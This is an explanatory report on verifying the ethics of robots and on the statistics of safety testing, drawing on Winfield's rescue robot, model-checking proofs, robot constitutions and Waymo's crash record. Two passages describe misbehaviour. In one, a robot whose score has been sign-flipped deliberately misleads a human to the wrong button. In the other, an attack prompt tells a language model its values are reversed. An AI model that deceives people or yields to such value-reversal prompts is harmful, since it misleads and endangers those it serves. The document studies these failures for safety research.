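They then added a second human stand-in, so that two headed for the hole at about the same time. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs. The robot rescued one stand-in in 16 runs, both in three and neither in 14. These counts agree with the paper, which reports at least one rescue in 58% of runs and two in 9%.

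In the 14 failures, the robot had time to save one of the two stand-ins. Winfield found from the videos that it "sometimes dithers". It started towards one, then changed course when it detected that the other was in danger, and by then it was too late to reach either. Each choice may well have been reasonable when the robot made it, since both stand-ins were in danger, but the sequence of choices caused the harm. A check that only tests whether each choice was the best available at the time could pass every decision in a run that ended with both stand-ins in the hole.

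A rule to finish one rescue before starting another would probably have helped. The researchers considered a rule for choosing whom to save but left it out, partly because Winfield thinks ethicists, not engineers, should write such rules. The robot also had advantages a home robot would lack. Overhead cameras tracked everyone's position, and the researchers had programmed the robot's model of the arena in advance, so the robot could not respond if the arena changed.

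### What the proofs about the consequence engine showed

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the consequence engine in a form that a model checker could handle. They gave it four unnamed actions to choose from. For each action, the simulator could predict any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. That makes 16 possible predictions for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four actions together.

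The checker went through all of them. The researchers proved that the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. They also proved that it selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole only if it predicts that each alternative would do the same or would make the human fall or collide. The researchers didn't have to specify the four actions, so the proof covers actions and situations they never considered, provided that the predictions fit into those four outcomes.

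They also put the engine into a complete robot in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. Two humans stood on one side, and at each step each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers proved that the robot always reached its own destination. They could not prove that the humans stayed out of the hole, because human 2 fell in with a probability of about 72%, although human 1 never did.

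The engine had not broken its rule. The robot could not detect that the humans were in danger until one of them moved, and its first move was always to a far corner, because that was the closest it could safely get to its destination. The hole was then between the robot and human 2. The engine compares the results of single actions, so it could not rate the corner as a bad place from which to help someone later. Similarly, a home robot that went to charge in the garage might choose correctly at every moment and still be behind a locked door when the resident fell.

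The simulation shows that a robot can make every decision in the verified order of priority and still let a person come to harm more often than not. The 72% figure does not indicate how often real robots would fail, because the grid was crude and the robot could cross it in one step.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, tied the proof more closely to a working robot by automatically translating its decision code for the model checker instead of rewriting it by hand. The small humanoid robot followed the laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and protecting itself third. In demonstrations run once each, the robot walked towards a dangerous object when a stand-in for a human ordered it to, but ignored the order while the stand-in was heading for danger.

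When the robot had two options to compare, the researchers could check in under a minute that it put the human's safety first. With three options, they gave up after a week. They then added some assumptions, mainly that if the robot ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C. With these assumptions, each proof took about three days on a desktop computer. They argue that checking three options is enough to verify the design, although the robot compared five when it rescued the stand-in.

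More computing power would let the robot compare more options, but it would not improve the robot's predictions. The robot predicted that a person walks in a straight line towards some object and stops when the robot comes within half a metre. A resident with dementia may do neither. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show that a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but they think engineers can show that its actions "are taken for the right reasons".

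### Doing only what is provably permissible

In all these designs the robot picks the best of the options it has. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, propose a stricter rule, under which a robot may do something only if it can prove that the act is permissible. People first choose an ethical code and translate it into deontic logic, a kind of logic with symbols for "ought" and "may". They add general truths, such as facts about time, and particular ones, such as the floor plan of the hospital where the robot works. The robot must find a proof from these premises before it acts. It must also do whatever the code makes obligatory, except where its obligations conflict. If it cannot reach a verdict, it pauses while people settle the matter.

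In one example, a hospital has two robots. One looks after a patient on life support, whose organs could save five other people. The other looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive drug. In the best outcome, the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the drug. Researchers wrote four ethical codes and used a theorem-proving program to check which of them guaranteed this outcome, and only one did. The example is tiny, and the researchers labelled the outcomes as good or bad themselves, but it shows how people could compare codes before any robot used them.

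The rule sensibly requires the robot to prove that an action is permitted before taking it. Suppose the code permits the home-help robot to push a door only if nobody is lying behind it. The robot cannot prove this when the bedroom door is closed, so it will call a person instead of pushing. Unlike the robots that act on their best guess, it does not treat a lack of information about the resident as a sign that the resident is fine.

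The robot cannot prove much else about a home either. It cannot prove that the tea is cool enough to drink or that the rug will not slip, and nobody would keep a robot that called someone every time it could not prove something. The engineers could let it assume some things, such as that nobody is behind a door unless it has detected someone. But if the resident were behind the door undetected, the robot could then prove that pushing it is permissible, and it would hurt them.

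Bringsjord and colleagues are more concerned about what happens when people fail in their duties. They use a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. A surgeon ought to perform a life-saving operation. If he performs it, he ought to tell the patient that he is going to. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. In fact, he does not perform it. This situation is ordinary, but standard deontic logic implies both that the surgeon ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to, which is a contradiction.

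This is a practical problem for a robot that acts on proofs, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. A robot that reasoned this way about a surgeon's lapse could prove any act permissible. Other deontic logics avoid the problem, and Bringsjord and colleagues were working on adapting them. They also recognise that proofs take time, and that their approach is useless where people cannot agree on a code and write it down. They recommend against giving robots life-or-death work in those places.

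### Wrong rankings and a single changed line

Proving that a robot follows its ranking of outcomes does not ensure good effects if the ranking is wrong. Dennis and colleagues list several faults in their own ranking. It puts any harm to a human above any harm to the robot, so the robot would let itself be destroyed to avoid coming slightly too close to somebody. It also rates an outcome as equally bad in every context, which they consider too simple for homes, where a resident's privacy may conflict with the need to report a problem. The proof could not reveal these faults because it showed only that the engine followed the priorities the researchers intended.

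In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) show that a small change can turn a good ranking of actions into a bad one. They used two humanoid robots, one of which stood in for a human playing a guessing game. The human has to go to one of two buttons without knowing which is correct, but the other robot knows. That robot predicts which button the human is heading for, then simulates five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. It scores each action by how far from the wrong button the human would end up.

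With this scoring, the robot waved and pointed to the correct button whenever the human was heading for the wrong one. The researchers then changed the one line of code that sets the score. When they made the score depend on the robot's own final position, the robot went to the correct button itself and ignored the human. When they put a minus sign in front of the human's score, the robot waited until the human was heading for the correct button and then pointed to the wrong one. If the human was already heading for the wrong button, the robot did nothing.

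All three versions of the robot used the same ability to predict what people will do and what is good for them. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent the misuse of ethical robots and that legislation is also needed. This seems right about deliberate misuse, since a failed proof will not stop a manufacturer who wants an aggressive robot. Verification is more useful against accidents. Model checking would reveal a minus sign that an engineer put in by mistake, as long as somebody repeated the check on the software the company installed. But the experiment does count against relying on good intentions alone. Physical limits, such as a motor too weak to break a bone, would still apply whichever sign the programmer typed.

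### Robots without a list of beliefs

All of this work depends on a decision-making program whose beliefs and goals engineers can read. A trained network has no readable list of beliefs and goals, and the methods for reading its internal activity recover only some of what it represents. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by having a readable program make the decisions and using networks for lower-level tasks. Dennis's design allows an image classifier to supply beliefs such as "person on the floor". The check would then cover what the robot does with that belief, but not whether the classifier is right.

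Many developers now also give the high-level choices to a trained model, usually one that handles both language and images. Engineers cannot check such a model against every combination of beliefs, but they can give it instructions in plain English. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws as impossible to program because they were in English, an objection that no longer holds. The researchers write a "robot constitution", a list of rules that they put before each request to the model, and then ask the model whether a proposed instruction violates it. When the instruction was for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the model answered that this violated the rule about fire hazards and suggested turning the stove off first.

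People could write these rules by hand, but the researchers wanted rules for rare dangers that a human author would forget. They started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. One model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and another edited the picture. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. To improve a rule, they had a language model invent a case in which following it would go wrong, amend the rule to fit, and repeat. For instance, Asimov's first law might stop a robot surgeon from saving a patient, because surgery injures people, so the amended law allows for minimising harm.

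This attempt to automate the search for unforeseen situations seems promising. The test, called the ASIMOV benchmark, includes scenes made in this way as well as situations based on hospital injury reports. In one, a school custodian has just mopped a corridor and has to decide whether to put up warning signs before the pupils come out. With the best constitution, the model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or a human-written one. Amending one constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

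Even with the best constitution, about one judgement in six differed from the human one. Some of these differences are matters of taste, because the benchmark's questions are about whether an instruction is undesirable, and people disagree about that. Still, 84.3% agreement is far from a proof that covers every case, and Sermanet and colleagues say their constitutions are not meant for uses that require safety guarantees.

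The score also measures something narrower than good decisions. The model judges each instruction after reading a description of the situation, but many of the bad instructions, such as "grab the chainsaw and swing it around", are bad in any situation. The researchers noticed this and collected a smaller set by hand, in which the right answer depends on the image. Even so, in the bedroom door example, the instruction is to take the resident a glass of water, and the image shows a closed door. A model that approved the instruction would probably be marked correct, because the people who label the examples cannot see through the door either.

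One of the generated constitutions tells the robot to seek guidance from human supervisors in unfamiliar situations, which could help. Like the duty to raise the alarm if nobody answers, this rule can apply even if nobody imagined a fall behind a door. But it depends on the model classing a stiff door and a silent room as unfamiliar.

Sermanet and colleagues also tried a reversal much like the minus sign, telling the model that its sense of good and bad was now reversed but that it must still obey its constitution. Long, detailed constitutions withstood this better than short ones. A short rule such as "do what is best for people" leaves nearly everything to the model's judgement, which the attack had corrupted. But a long list of specific rules is more likely to give no useful guidance in a situation its writers did not foresee.

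### Whether rules and values carry over

Developers can also train values into a model and hope that it will apply them in situations outside the training data. If that worked reliably, it would come close to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked for. But a good test score would not show that it had worked, because a robot trained on thousands of scenes with doors might do well in tests with doors without doing any better elsewhere.

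Sermanet and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that written rules can help in situations other than those that prompted them. The constitutions they generated from edited pictures of homes and offices also improved the model's judgements about the situations based on hospital injury reports. This evidence applies to written rules, not to trained values.

In both sets, however, the model reads a description of the situation, which often mentions the danger. The home-help robot observes only that a door will not open and that nobody answers. Neither rules nor values will help unless it infers from this that someone may be hurt.

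## What "good in most cases" means and how much evidence it takes

Nobody can guarantee what the home-help robot will do for a resident who has collapsed behind a door, but its manufacturer could make the weaker claim that it has good effects in most cases. People trust surgeons and bus drivers on roughly that basis. Testers can check the claim by counting, but they first have to decide what to count, because "most cases" could mean most conceivable situations, most situations weighted by how often they occur, most robots, or a good average outcome.

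### Most of what?

Suppose the designers list twenty unusual circumstances, such as a wet floor or a visitor in the hall, which can combine in about a million ways. A robot that fails only when none of the twenty is present, as on an ordinary quiet evening, handles all the combinations except one but fails almost every day. A robot that works only on quiet evenings may still serve its resident well most of the time, even though it fails in nearly every conceivable situation.

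Counting situations as often as they occur avoids this problem, but it can hide what happens to individual households. Suppose each robot opens a door 20 times a day and injures someone once in every 100,000 openings. Its effects are then good in 99.999% of openings. Over ten years, each robot opens a door 73,000 times. If the injuries occur independently, about 52% of the robots will have hurt someone in that time, so "good in most cases" is false when each robot counts as one case.

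The average outcome depends on how bad the failures are as well as how often they happen. Suppose bringing a drink through a door scores one point and breaking a resident's hip scores minus 10,000. With one broken hip in 100,000 door openings, the average is about 0.9 points per opening. With one in 5,000, it is about minus one, even though 99.98% of openings go well. The average can also be good while the same few people suffer most of the harm, which is likely here because frail residents fall more often.

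The word "case" also needs a definition. The humanoid's door-opening policy issues fifty commands a second, or 180,000 an hour. If one in a million were dangerous, the policy would issue a dangerous command about every five and a half hours.

Testers usually measure a robot's failures per hour, mile or task in ordinary use, because ordinary use samples situations at the rate they occur. If they also know how long each robot will operate and how much harm a failure does, they can estimate the share of robots that will hurt someone and the average outcome.

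### The zero-failure rule

A robot that fails in 1% of trials has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without failing, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that a robot fails less often than that. The 1% robot would have only a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without failing.

In general, if each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 1 − C. For small p, that works out as:

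trials needed without a failure ≈ −ln(1 − C) ÷ p

Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, testers need about 3/p trials for 95% confidence. For 99%, they need about 4.6/p. To show at 95% confidence that the home-help robot injures someone in fewer than one door opening in 100,000, they would need 300,000 openings without an injury. That would take one robot 41 years, or a hundred robots five months.

The rule requires much more testing for rarer failures. To show that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for a single machine. Each failure during the test increases the total number of trials needed, to about 4.7/p after one failure and about 6.3/p after two.

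Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the stated bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the robot is safe enough. If a regulator tests 1,000 designs, nearly 50 will pass even though all 1,000 are slightly too dangerous.

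### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

The figure of one failure in a billion hours comes from civil aviation, which requires it of some safety-critical equipment. In 1993 two pairs of researchers argued that testing could not show that complex software met this requirement.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli point out that engineers can seldom test more than ten because such systems are expensive.

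Even if engineers repair the software whenever it fails and extrapolate the improvement, testing can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that it would take about 340,000 years to appear.

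Running the tests faster than real time helps when a system receives inputs slowly. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the test would take just over a year. At that speed, testing saves no time for a flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second or a robot that acts fifty times a second. Someone also has to determine whether each answer was right.

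The other paper was Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall examining testing, extrapolation, backup systems and good engineering practice as separate kinds of evidence. They found that combining them supported stronger claims, but that these often still fell short of the target by several orders of magnitude. People could then use the system with limited confidence, refuse to use it, or openly accept a less demanding target.

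By 2011, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that this had made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulator was accurate and whether the program that checked the results could be trusted. The limit on what engineers can show depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed numerical limit, though some later writers supposed they had.

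### Adding what engineers knew before the test

A 2016 RAND Corporation study applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure rule, a driverless car would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. By the time of the study, Google had offered the US Congress 1.4 million miles of road tests as evidence.

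This calculation leaves out anything engineers knew about the car before it started driving. They may have verified its emergency-stop system or tested it for billions of miles in simulation. Bayesian statistics lets them include this knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating those probabilities as test results come in. But when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and nobody can justify a precise probability for every possible rate.

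Zhao and colleagues therefore use a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Many sets of starting probabilities fit that statement, and the method picks the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. If the test has no failures, the worst case has only two possibilities:

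- The car just meets the engineers' goal of being a hundred times safer than a human, with a probability of 90%.
- The car is very slightly more dangerous than a human, with a probability of 10%.

The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1 and have to roughly double, to 19 to 1, for 95% confidence. Each mile without a death raises them slightly, because a dangerous car is less likely than a safe one to drive a mile without a death. Reaching 19 to 1 takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence that they have met the goal, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to rise by a factor of 171 to reach 19 to 1. That takes 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure.

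The method makes good use of earlier evidence, but its result depends heavily on the engineers' starting confidence that they have met the goal. By the same calculation, engineers who began 95% confident would need no test miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests deriving the starting figure from history, by checking how many similar systems that had been proved free of safety faults turned out to have none after long use. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting such records. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a starting confidence of 90% is justified or optimistic.

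The engineers might justify high confidence in a simple component of a household robot, such as a force limiter. They would have much less basis for claiming that the whole robot is a hundred times safer than a human carer, because its safety depends on how it behaves in situations like the one at the bedroom door.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance that RAND calculated. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. The human counts below are the crashes that average drivers would have had over the same distance.

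| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 182 | about 1,023 |
| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | about 3 | about 58 |

For injuries, this is strong evidence. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Chance could account for only a few percentage points of the difference, because 182 crashes are enough to measure the rate fairly precisely. The human figure includes the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without them, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

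Researchers outside Waymo found similar results. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US insurers' road-safety institute, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers reviewed the crash reports themselves and kept only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. They found 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, although they relied on Waymo for the mileage.

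Waymo's cars did not cause most of the crashes they were in. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examines 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag during a seven-month period. In 48 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo.

The comparison also leaves out some harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and the car stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV driving around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo counts only crashes on surface streets in which something touches its car, so it excludes this crash on both grounds. The human figures have the same exclusions, so the comparison is fair, but neither figure includes the harm a vehicle can cause by blocking the way without being touched. The 82% also does not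 apply to freeways.

### What the same miles show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. But at least two people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists a January 2025 crash in San Francisco as the first fatal one involving an empty driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The collision threw the rider into the path of another car. The crash report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, gives the Waymo's speed as 8 miles per hour.

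There were probably not many more. Waymo's count of crashes with a serious injury or a death is about three, though it leaves out any whose police report the company could not get.

The zero-failure rule behind RAND's 275 million miles requires that no deaths occur, so it no longer applies to Waymo's record, which includes two. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had that same death rate, there would be a 43% chance of two deaths or fewer. If their rate were 80% lower, there would still be a 12% chance of two or more. Two deaths are therefore consistent with either a large improvement or none. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate than the national one, Waymo would need about 578 million miles in total with no further deaths.

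The national rate is also a rough standard, because it includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo advises against using it.

If researchers leave out deaths that the Waymo didn't cause, which might bring the count back to zero, they should also leave out deaths that human drivers were involved in but didn't cause. If those are half of the human total, the rate to beat is half as high, and the zero-failure rule requires 550 million miles instead of 275 million.

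The evidence on injuries still makes a reduction in deaths likely, since many fatal crashes start in the same way as crashes that injure people. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. It reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Conservative Bayesian inference can use earlier evidence of this kind. But deaths may not have fallen by the same 95% as serious crashes in general. At least two of Waymo's three or so serious crashes were fatal, compared with only about one in twenty for human drivers by these figures. With so few crashes, that difference may well be due to chance.

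The mileage also comes from many versions of the software. Waymo combines them because each version alone has too few miles, and researchers did the same with earlier technologies such as automatic braking. This is a sensible way to measure the cars' effect on road safety so far, but a weaker basis for predicting how the next version will perform, since it might have a fault that none of its predecessors had. Zhao and colleagues treat a major software update, or a move to another country, as a change that may alter the failure rate. Earlier miles then count only to the extent that engineers can justify a link between the old rate and the new one.

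Before driverless services became common, observers often judged self-driving cars by how frequently test drivers had to take over. Zhao and colleagues warn that using this as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. Test drivers who come to trust the car may intervene less even when they should, and companies would have a reason to reduce interventions instead of accidents.

### How little testing household robots have had

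The police and the regulator record the harm done by driverless cars, which do one job. Household robots do many jobs, and no comparable record exists of the injuries they cause. Researchers typically report how often a robot finished its task, from tests that are tiny by comparison. The table gives standard 95% confidence intervals for some of the robot experiments described earlier.

| Test | Result | Range for the true rate |
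|---|---|---|
| *SO-101 Bench*, putting an object in a real bin | 3 successes in 9 trials | 7% to 70% |
| The same policy in simulation | 9 successes in 9 trials | 66% to 100% |
| Winfield's robot, rescuing at least one of two stand-ins | 19 successes in 33 runs | 39% to 75% |
| Korchi and Waga's simulated navigation | 0 collisions in 324 missions | 0% to 1.1% |

Nine trials were enough to show that something was badly wrong in the real bin task, but they are too few to show that a robot is reliable. A policy that succeeded in all nine could still fail a third of the time.

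Small differences between success rates are also hard to confirm. The humanoid that opened unfamiliar doors succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert human operators. If those were the true rates, researchers would need roughly 2,600 trials with the robot and as many with the operators to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual level of confidence. The result is good evidence that the robot did about as well as the experts, but much weaker evidence that it did better.

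For household robots, the number of homes may matter more than the number of trials. Testers who watch a robot make the same bed fifty times learn little about how it will do in other people's bedrooms. Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, which was a serious effort by the standards of the field. Even if the robots had harmed nobody in those homes, by the zero-failure rule they might still harm someone in nearly one home out of ten.

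Some reliability targets can be verified with a practical amount of testing. Zhao and colleagues consider a robot that inspects offshore rigs, for which showing fewer than one failure in 1,000 miles would be enough. This takes 3,000 miles without a failure under the zero-failure rule, or fewer than 1,000 under conservative Bayesian inference with strong earlier evidence. A manufacturer could similarly show that a home robot drops fewer than one cup in 1,000, since a handful of robots could handle 3,000 cups in a few weeks.

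Testers can also stage a rare event instead of waiting for it. Suppose a resident collapses behind a closed door once in every 50 years that a robot spends in a home. To show that the robot responds well at least 99% of the time, its makers need to see it handle about 300 such collapses without a mistake. Waiting for real ones would take 15,000 robot-years. With a weighted dummy and a few doors, the makers could finish in a week, but they can stage only the events that somebody has thought of.

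For everything else, the makers have to rely on ordinary use. If a million home robots each worked three hours a day, they would accumulate three billion hours in under three years, enough to test even the aviation standard. But most of that evidence would come after the robots were in people's homes, and the residents would bear the risk of producing it.

### Whether the next case resembles the last

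All these figures, from RAND's 275 million miles to the nine trials with a bin, assume that future cases will resemble those in the sample. The simplest calculations also assume that failures are independent, which may be false if a whole fleet shares faulty software. More trials reduce uncertainty only if these assumptions hold.

Crash rates can vary a lot even between cities where the same company operates. Waymo's cars had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin, 84% below the rate for local drivers, and 0.86 in Los Angeles, 65% below. Both reductions are large, so it would be reasonable to expect a large one in another warm American city. The data are much less useful for predicting how the cars would perform on snow, because the cities in the sample get hardly any.

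Conditions in a home can change from one evening to the next. Suppose the home-help robot has opened the bedroom door 300 times without hurting anyone. The zero-failure rule then gives 95% confidence that it would cause an injury in fewer than 1% of openings like those. On the night of the fall, the door is stiff and nobody has answered. The relevant sample is the times the robot pushed a stiff door after hearing no reply, and there may be none among the 300.

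## Why "good in most cases" may not be enough

Suppose the manufacturer of the home-help robot has gathered plenty of evidence, and the robot had good effects in nearly all the cases its testers recorded. The manufacturer would like to conclude that it should start selling the robot. Its reasoning runs:

1. The robot has had good effects in most cases so far.
2. So it will have good effects in most cases in future.
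3. So it is good to deploy.

The step from 1 to 2 fails if somebody starts looking for the robot's weaknesses. The step from 2 to 3 relies on a count of good cases, which ignores how bad the failures are, whether they all happen on the same day, and who suffers them. Manufacturers usually say they will fix failures as they turn up, which works only if there are not too many kinds of failure.

### A rare loss can outweigh all the gains

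As the earlier example of broken hips showed, a robot's average effect can be bad even if nearly every task goes well. If 9,999 tasks in 10,000 are worth +1 each and the other is worth −20,000, the average is about −1 per task.

Expected value is a better test than the share of good cases, and it would keep this robot off the market. But calculating it requires an estimate of the rare loss. Testers who watch 10,000 tasks have a 37% chance of never seeing the loss, in which case they will record a perfect average of +1. They have a 26% chance of seeing it at least twice, which would make the robot look even worse than it is.

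The robot breaks even if the loss happens about once in 20,000 tasks. By the zero-failure rule, testers need about 60,000 tasks without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the loss is rarer than that. If the loss is 2 million instead of 20,000, they need about 6 million tasks. So the worse an accident would be, the more testing they need to rule out that it outweighs the benefits.

Losses also vary widely in size. Suppose a loss of 10 happens once in 100 tasks, a loss of 100 once in 1,000, and so on up to a loss of a million once in 10 million. Each of these six sizes adds 0.1 to the average loss per task, for a total of 0.6. Testers who watch 1,000 tasks will probably see only the two smallest sizes, and may estimate the average loss at about 0.2.

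Engineers can sometimes estimate a loss before it happens. For example, they know that a robot carrying boiling water may scald someone, and doctors know how serious scalds are. But that estimate would still leave out the resident behind the bedroom door.

### Why a billion test miles may fix almost nothing

Testing should improve a robot as well as measure it, because engineers repair the faults they find. How much the robot improves depends on how many kinds of fault it has. Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) shows this with two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise about once in a million miles. Both cars drive a billion test miles, which Koopman calculates is roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world.

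| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | once in 100 million miles | once in 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds that turn up | all 100, about ten times each | about 1,000, nearly all of them once |
| Miles between surprises after repairs | almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

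The engineers make ten times as many repairs to the second car, but it improves only slightly because 99% of the kinds of problem never turned up in testing. To see half of them, the engineers would have to test for about 69 billion miles, about 255 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had travelled by the end of June 2026. Even this slight improvement assumes that every repair works and introduces no new faults.

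The second car has a heavy tail, meaning that much of its risk comes from very many kinds of event, each very rare. Koopman suggests tentatively that real roads are like this. Engineers can get some idea of whether they are by checking how often surprises repeat. About 900 of the first car's 1,000 surprises would be of a kind it had already met, compared with about five of the second car's.

Waymo's recent recalls seem to involve both common and rare situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down for an impassable flooded lane on a faster road but fail to stop. Floods are common enough that testers should encounter them again. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes another recall that followed a much more unusual event, which engineers could drive a very long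 way without seeing again. A Waymo was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed.

Simulators and test tracks help only with surprises that somebody has thought of. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concludes that if the distribution of surprises has a heavy tail, a "drive/fail/fix" process may never make a car acceptably safe.

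Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, reply that the real difficulty is that dangerous events of any kind are rare, and that the shape of the tail is not essential. They complain that people talk about the "long-tail challenge" without defining it.

Liu and Feng argue that a network has trouble learning from rare dangerous examples. At each step of training, an algorithm estimates from a batch of examples how to adjust the network's weights. Suppose one example in a million is dangerous, and the ordinary examples contribute nothing useful on average. The ordinary examples still add random noise, which obscures the little useful information in the dangerous ones. Liu and Feng prove, under simplifying assumptions, that ignoring the ordinary examples would make the variance of the estimate at least a million times smaller. In general, the factor is at least 1 divided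 by the share of examples that are dangerous. They add that the problem gets worse as a car gets safer, because a car that has a tenth as many dangerous encounters must drive ten times as far to collect the same number of dangerous examples.

This disagreement is smaller than it looks. Each kind of surprise is a thousand times rarer for Koopman's second car than for the first, so the test misses most of them. Liu and Feng are right that rarity makes learning hard even with only one kind of danger. But the number of kinds still determines whether engineers can remove the danger by fixing one fault at a time.

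It also affects which of Liu and Feng's remedies will help. One is to collect or generate more rare events and train on those. Tesla, for example, has proposed comparing what human drivers do with what its software would have done, to find moments worth studying. Training on rare events suits the first car, whose engineers can learn to recognise all 100 kinds. The second car needs their next remedy, which is to make networks reason better about things they have never met. People typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, without meeting most of the dangers they will later handle. Liu and Feng think that models trained on language and images show promise here, although such models still produce made-up information.

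They also suggest making dangerous situations less common, for instance by driving defensively. A home-help robot could do something similar by calling out before it opens any door.

### A thousand robots failing on the same day

Two fleets of 1,000 home robots can have the same average failure rate but differ in how many robots fail at once. In the first fleet, each robot has a 2% chance of failing on any given day, whatever the others do. In the second, all the robots run the same software, and all of them fail together on 2% of days. In both fleets, each robot works on 98% of days, and an average of 20 robots fail per day.

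If the robots fail independently, the number that fail in a day is between about 11 and 29 on 95% of days, so the manufacturer can hire enough people to visit those homes. The probability that all 1,000 fail on the same day is about 1 in 10¹⁶⁹⁹. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the visiting team has nothing to do for weeks at a time, but on about seven days a year all 1,000 residents need help at once.

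Koopman applied similar numbers to driverless taxis when Yoshida interviewed him after the San Francisco blackout for *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* Human drivers react to an emergency in different ways, whereas "computer drivers all react the same way". Engineers call the result a common cause failure.

Correlation also weakens the evidence from tests. Testers who watched the correlated fleet for one day would have a 98% chance of recording 1,000 robot-days without a failure. If they applied the zero-failure rule to those 1,000 robot-days, they would conclude that the failure rate was below 0.3%, when it is 2%. Because they observed only one independent day, they would need about 149 days without a failure to show that the rate is below 2%, however many robots they watched.

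People's failures are partly correlated too. A snowstorm stops human drivers as well as driverless cars, and an outbreak of flu can keep many carers at home in the same week. Shared software also has a large advantage, because one repair improves every robot overnight. A manufacturer can try each update in ten homes before sending it to the rest, which would catch many faulty updates before they did much damage.

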